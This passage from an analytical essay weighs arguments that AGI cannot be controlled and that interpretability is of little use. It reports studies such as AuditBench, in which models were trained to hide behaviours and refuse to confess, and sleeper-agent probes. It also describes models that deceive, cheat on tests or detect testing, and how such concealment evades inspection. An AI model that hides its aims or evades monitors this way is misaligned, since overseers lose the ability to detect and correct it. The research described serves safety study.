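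*Bounded Alignment* (2025) shows that someone can accept limits on control without accepting Landry's conclusion. The paper holds that near-total control of AGI agents is unattainable even in principle, and proposes aiming for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone affected. Gumbau Mezquita uses a much stricter standard in part of his work on verification, under which a single violation on any possible input makes a system misaligned. Proving that a system will fail somewhere would not prove that it will cause extinction, since most failures would not kill everyone. The strict standard still has some appeal because one failure could cause extinction.

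### Christiano's criticism and the debate over solvability

The best-known response to Landry came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. After what he described as a light reading, he wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He had followed links to an essay in which Landry claimed it was "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI was 100% impossible. In the same essay, Landry compared his proof to Galois theory and Gödel's theorem, which both show what certain mathematical methods cannot do.

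Christiano said he would welcome an argument of that type but could not find one. The essay referred to unspecified limits on engineering, relied on an undefined term and gave no reference for the full proof. He thought its appeals to the halting problem and Rice's theorem were at best an allegory. He also made the substantive objection that having a child changes the world in complicated and unpredictable ways too, and that the essay did not explain why building an AI was different. He acknowledged that the scientific community might have a blind spot, and said the next step was probably a clearer explanation.

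Ellen replied that Christiano had judged years of work by one overview, and that readers in 1931 might have dismissed a summary of Gödel's theorem in the same way. He also complained of a double standard, because Christiano had written that "it feels to me like it should be possible" to avoid egregious misalignment, and nobody had demanded proof. He answered the point about the child by saying that people share a substrate and its needs, while AGI would need conditions that kill people. Landry added that he had chosen the "100%" wording to identify readers who cared more about social signals than rigorous reasoning.

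Ellen's answer about the child is relevant, and he is right that the possibility of safe AGI also lacks a proof. The comparison with Gödel is weaker, because Gödel published a proof that other mathematicians could check. It is not surprising that a busy reader gave up. Ellen himself recalled that some of Landry's answers in their first call sounded like "a word salad", and that he needed months to understand the argument. He and Landry now call it "formal reasoning" instead of a "proof". Christiano was right that the essay asserted an impossibility without demonstrating it, though his comment does not refute the thesis.

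In the comments on Ellen's 2023 post about whether the control problem is solvable, one reader accepted that the needs of machines would exert real pressure but doubted that this pressure must always determine the outcome. The reader suggested, for example, that machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replied that this was like expecting every member of an invasive species to leave Australia, when some would do better by staying. The reader then mentioned India's sacred cows, which humans, a more intelligent species, have refrained from eating for many generations. Ellen answered that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, and that humans and cows need similar conditions.

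The example of the cows shows that a useful resource can remain unexploited for a long time, though it doesn't prove that an AGI could restrain itself. The commenter concluded that Ellen's points supported a claim of practical difficulty, not logical impossibility. Ellen said that practical unsolvability would also be reason enough to restrict AI development, which may be true but is a different claim from the one in his title.

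### Restatements and the attempt at a theorem

Will Petillo restates the argument most clearly in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped check for accuracy. He divides the argument into nine steps and claims only that it is plausible. By contrast, the series *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents the theory as a claim that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle".

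Petillo's fifth step is that an AGI would need more control to preserve its values than any system could have. He leaves the proof out of scope and gives an intuition instead. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so physicists can predict the pressure. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a forecast can grow until the forecast is useless. Petillo asks whether the world is more like the gas or the three bodies. It probably resembles each in different respects, so the comparison does not settle how much control is possible.

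Commenters agreed that Petillo's fifth step was the crux, and one asked for a link to the proof. Ellen warned that his answer would be unsatisfying, because the reasoning used an unfamiliar analytical language and readers would first have to understand its premises. Another commenter doubted that small errors must compound, since engineers keep complicated systems running with very low failure rates. A defender of the thesis pointed to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight after several minor lapses combined. The accident shows that careful control sometimes fails, which the commenter had not denied, but not that failures accumulate until every aircraft crashes.

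Ellen wrote about evolution and control again in several posts between July and October 2025. In August he listed mistakes he thought researchers made. They imagined evolution as a program running on a computer, when it works through every physical interaction between parts and their environment. They expected machine evolution to be as slow as biological evolution. And by "control" they meant only giving an AI the right goals, whereas control engineers mean using sensors and actuators to constrain physical effects. These distinctions make the thesis easier to understand, but they include no estimate of how strong selection would be.

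The most serious attempt to fill the gap began with conversations between Landry and Anders Sandberg, known for his work on humanity's long-term future. A call for collaborators in late 2024, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, acknowledged that nobody had yet proved uncontainability in mathematical notation. Landry had formalised his reasoning partly in computer programs and partly in his own analytical language, so other researchers could not easily check it.

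"Hashiness" refers to hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that changing one bit produces an unrelated output. Sandberg proposed representing an AGI and the system that controls it as simple functions with binary inputs and outputs, which would differ in complexity and in how thoroughly they mix information. If similar actions by the AGI had similar results, a simple controller could rule out whole groups of dangerous actions. With enough mixing, safe actions would closely resemble lethal ones, and a controller simpler than the AGI might be unable to tell them apart. This is a sensible way to make the dispute precise, because it turns the general remark that control has limits into a question about how those limits change as a system grows.

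The team planned to draft at least one paper by April 2025. In September 2025, *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* described the project as "a first, exploratory step" towards finding which parameters matter for controlling an agent. It named Sandberg as research lead, Landry as supervisor and Ellen as project lead. No paper proving uncontainability appears to have followed, and Ellen's list of posts up to April 2026 includes none.

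Even a successful proof would have covered only part of Landry's thesis. The project's plan left the argument for convergence on extinction for later work. Also, a theorem about simple functions would apply to a real AGI only if the consequences of the AGI's actions were similarly scrambled.

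## Whether partial detection helps, and whether it speeds up AI development

Some readers accepted that interpretability would miss many dangers but could not see why that made it useless. One LessWrong commenter compared Ellen to someone who dismisses antibiotics because many infections aren't bacterial, even though antibiotics save people whose infections are. Another commenter called it absurd to think that discovering AI models "plotting to overthrow humanity" would not help avert that risk.

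Ellen answered that a doomsday device made safe in some ways but not others is still lethal, and that working on the fixable problems distracts people from the main point, which is that they shouldn't build it. He argued that if AGI is going to kill everyone by some less direct route, it hardly matters whether researchers are fairly good at detecting deliberate plots.

The second commenter said this was like seeing no value in stopping a nuclear attack because the attacker might return with nanotechnology. People who survive the first attack have time to prepare for the next one. Developers who could remove deliberate deception could also work safely with more capable AI systems and use them to improve other safety measures. Evidence of a plot inside a real model would also persuade sceptics much better than speculation, which would help every proposed solution, including not building AGI.

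Ellen thought developers would use any such success to justify building larger models, so the safety margin would soon disappear. He considered it extremely unlikely that researchers would detect a plot in time and everyone would then agree to stop. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Nanda, was also somewhat sceptical that evidence from a model's internals could convince people that the model was deceptive. A chart of activations probably wouldn't persuade many politicians, but researchers could use it to choose which situations to test, and a record of the model misbehaving in one of those tests might persuade them.

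An invented example shows how much of this disagreement depends on Landry's thesis that AGI will eventually kill everyone. Suppose that people build AGI, that deliberate plotting by AI carries a 20% risk of human extinction, and that inspection averts half of that risk. Let *q* be the probability that Landry is right. If he is right, everyone dies eventually whether or not anyone inspects the AGI, so inspection adds nothing to long-run survival. If he is wrong, it adds 10 percentage points. The expected gain, in percentage points, is therefore

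10(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 0.5, the gain is 5 points. If *q* is 0.9, the gain is 1 point, which would still be an enormous benefit from a small research field. The gain is zero only if *q* is exactly 1, so Ellen's claim that interpretability contributes nothing requires certainty about Landry's thesis. The arguments for the thesis do not come close to justifying that certainty. Averting a takeover this century would also matter even if humanity did not survive in the long run, because Landry says the process could take up to 500 years, and many generations could live in that time.

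### Predicting an AGI from its internals

Park is pessimistic for a different reason. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, he argues that AGI will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict what it will do faster than running it. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every orbit in between. Ecologists often have no such shortcut for an ecosystem, and Park thinks a large neural network interacting with its environment is more like the ecosystem. Even complete knowledge of the network would not make up for missing knowledge of the environment.

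Park cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as a predictable failure. He thinks simple, coarse-grained models can make reliable predictions about complex systems, but only a few. For instance, biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters, but most other traits are much harder to predict. He would therefore rely on simple safety plans, such as limiting the actions available to an AGI.

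A commenter named Erik agreed that nobody could predict an AGI's every action but doubted that safety required it. People cannot predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. If researchers looked inside an unfamiliar chess network and found it searching through possible moves and giving high values to winning positions, they could reasonably guess, without seeing a game, that it played well. Similarly, they might find an AI checking whether it was still in a training environment, change the result of that check, and see whether it began to scam people. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic but said nothing in Park's argument ruled it out.

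Another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, thought the comparison with brains was too pessimistic because neuroscientists have almost none of the advantages that researchers have with artificial networks. Those researchers know every connection in a network and the data it was trained on. They can also read all its activations at once, make exact changes and repeat an experiment on identical copies.

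Park made a more modest claim in his replies. He expected interpretability to progress slowly and doubted that it would do so in time. He also thought deceptive intent would be scattered through a network's fine details, much as many interacting genes affect an animal's sex drive, so a detector that worked in familiar environments might fail in a new one. One commenter pointed out that he kept switching between predictions that are "likely to be valid" and ones that are "guaranteed to be valid". Almost no science offers guarantees. Chemists still predict unfamiliar cases quite well, while ecologists predict them badly, and it is hard to know in advance which of them interpretability will resemble. This seems the best answer to Park. His preferred alternative, running the system under tight security to see what it does, also has an obvious drawback as a way to find out whether the system will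 turn on its operators when it gets the chance.

Remmelt Ellen thought Park had, if anything, understated the problem. A computer can at least run an irreducible algorithm, but the noise and chaos in a real ecosystem mean that no computer could simulate it faithfully. He told Erik that plots and deception were the easiest cases to detect. AlphaZero's world is a board with fixed rules, while an AGI would act in the open world. In a comment under his own post, Ellen then gave six conditions that a misalignment would have to meet before inspectors could detect and correct it well enough:

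1. The AGI's code represents it explicitly, so that it does not arise only from the AGI's interactions with the world.
2. Its important details survive the inspector's simplified summary, so that someone can compare them with human values.
3. Inspectors catch virtually every instance of it over the long term.
4. It may be complicated but not chaotic, so its effects do not grow unpredictably.
5. It is simpler to model than the inspection system itself.
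6. It does not occur in a self-modifying AGI whose long-term effects nobody can predict.

The first condition points to a real gap. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger's related warning that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so, but could still form one when the opportunity came.

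The other conditions are less convincing. The third describes what inspectors would need to eliminate a danger, but the antibiotics objection was about reducing it. The fifth has the same weakness as Ellen's regress of monitors, because recognising that a model is lying may be much easier than modelling everything it might do. The sixth nearly settles the matter by definition, because Ellen's AGI modifies itself and he believes its long-term effects are unpredictable. A plot in a fixed model that developers are testing before release could meet most of the conditions.

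### What internal methods have found

Researchers have since tested internal methods on models that hide something. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

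Internal inspection made a clear difference for one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. With ordinary questioning, the investigator identified the bias in one run out of 16. It succeeded in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each meant to have a single meaning. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. This is roughly what Erik had in mind, since the investigator used internal evidence to decide what to ask and the model's answers to confirm the bias.

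However, the investigator did better still, with 15 successes out of 16, when a helper AI wrote many varied prompts and nobody looked inside the model. The same was true overall. Ordinary questioning succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best of these prompting tools in 58%. These results support, on this benchmark, Segerie's 2023 complaint that people can probably achieve whatever they want from interpretability better without it.

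Whether internal tools helped also depended on how the models had learned to hide. Among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The team had trained the models only to change what they said, so this drop is weak evidence against Nanda's 2022 argument that training a model's outputs would not teach it to hide its thoughts. It is weak because two of the five internal tools work by altering the model's answers, and because the investigator sometimes failed to follow up good clues. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of such tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding.

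Internal methods should be most useful when a model's explanation of its decisions is false, and *Pando* (2026) tests this. The researchers trained models to follow a known decision rule and varied whether the models explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as every internal method. When they were false or missing, some internal methods helped, especially those that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Most of the others failed even with full access to the network.

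Simple methods have often done best. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise some property from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a successful test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. Ordinary evaluations missed the hidden behaviour, but in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. He also says that when Anthropic studied whether its Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested, adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex techniques.

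More ambitious methods have had a worse record. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to its work on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, AI Frontiers reports. The same article describes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the team found a group of components involved in one task, but their explanation of those components became less accurate when they slightly changed the task's format, which supports Ellen's worry about distribution shift.

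Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic route, and perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards. By 2025 he had given up both beliefs. He argues that current tools miss features and that researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. To certify a model as honest, they would have to prove that it contained no deceptive circuit, and he doubts they could ever be confident of that. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a particular model is misaligned. He makes one large exception to his forecast, because he does not know what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

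He still wants interpretability as one layer among several. If a behavioural test misses 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses half, and their mistakes are independent, the two together miss only 10%. This is a good reason to keep an unreliable method, provided its mistakes differ from those of the other tests.

This evidence supports Ellen's claim that inspection is insufficient, but it also shows that inspection can reveal some hidden behaviours in current models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that methods that find behaviours planted by researchers may not find those that arise naturally. The evidence cannot test the claim that interpretability contributes nothing in the long term. Every behaviour in these experiments was a disposition stored in a model's weights. None of the models built its own hardware or competed with other machines to persist, so the experiments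 provide no evidence about whether substrate-needs convergence would occur.

### False confidence and faster progress

In the post, Ellen argues that interpretability creates false confidence and helps companies with align-washing, but does not say that the research makes AI more capable. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, made that claim in *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety* in August 2023. He predicted that most of the research "will lead to capabilities, not oversight", because AI companies have strong incentives to use any improvement and little incentive to accept control. He called the work of Olah's team brilliant but extremely early, and thought it was more useful to companies such as Anthropic as "safety-washing" than as protection against extinction.

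Segerie gave two examples of interpretability research improving AI. The first was induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. He said that understanding them had helped people design better network architectures. The second was the logit lens, which shows what word a model would choose if it stopped at an intermediate layer. If the choice is already settled by then, the model can skip the remaining layers and answer faster. Segerie admitted that the paper describing this shortcut used a very similar method but did not cite the logit lens, so the shortcut's inventors may not have needed interpretability research.

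The charge that interpretability speeds up AI development could be true, but it is poorly supported. Neither example suggests a large acceleration. Reviewing his post around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote that he had probably been wrong to call interpretability harmful, and that it had not significantly boosted capabilities so far. He did not rule out that it might one day lead to a much more efficient way of training AI.

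Interpretability could speed up the adoption of AI more easily than its development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says companies avoid AI in many financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. He expects better interpretability to help. If he is right, it would remove one obstacle to adoption. Wider use would be good if the systems were safe enough, but dangerous if they only appeared to be.

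The charge that interpretability creates false confidence is the best supported. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, say false confidence may be its "most insidious risk". They imagine auditors who examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit, when the circuit is in the other 70%. Careful work can mislead too. One team explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra, a second team showed that the explanation was incomplete, and a third found that both teams' explanations were incomplete. The survey recommends that auditors state how much of a model they examined and never treat internal evidence as sufficient alone. This would reduce the risk without abandoning the research, although companies might leave out the caveats when marketing their models.

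Companies do present interpretability in hopeful terms. Amodei suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, and he hopes for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Ellen says OpenAI used attractive images from its Microscope tool to suggest that it was making progress on alignment. But DeepMind publicised its disappointing results, and *AuditBench* found that internal tools did worse than prompting, even though several of its authors work at Anthropic. These publications are evidence that the field's main purpose isn't advertising, though company leaders may still choose what to emphasise. To show actual harm, Ellen would need a case in which reassuring interpretability results led a company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided, and he does not give one.

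If such cases are common, they could reverse the result of the survival example. Suppose people have a small chance of deciding against AGI, and reassuring research lowers that chance by 2 percentage points. If Landry is right, AGI is fatal, so humanity's chance of survival also falls by 2 points. With *q* at 0.9, the expected loss is 1.8 points, which outweighs the gain of about 1 point from detecting plots. With *q* at 0.5, the loss is 1 point and the gain is about 5. But interpretability could also improve long-run survival, even if Landry is right, if researchers found a plot inside a real model and this frightened governments into stopping AGI development.
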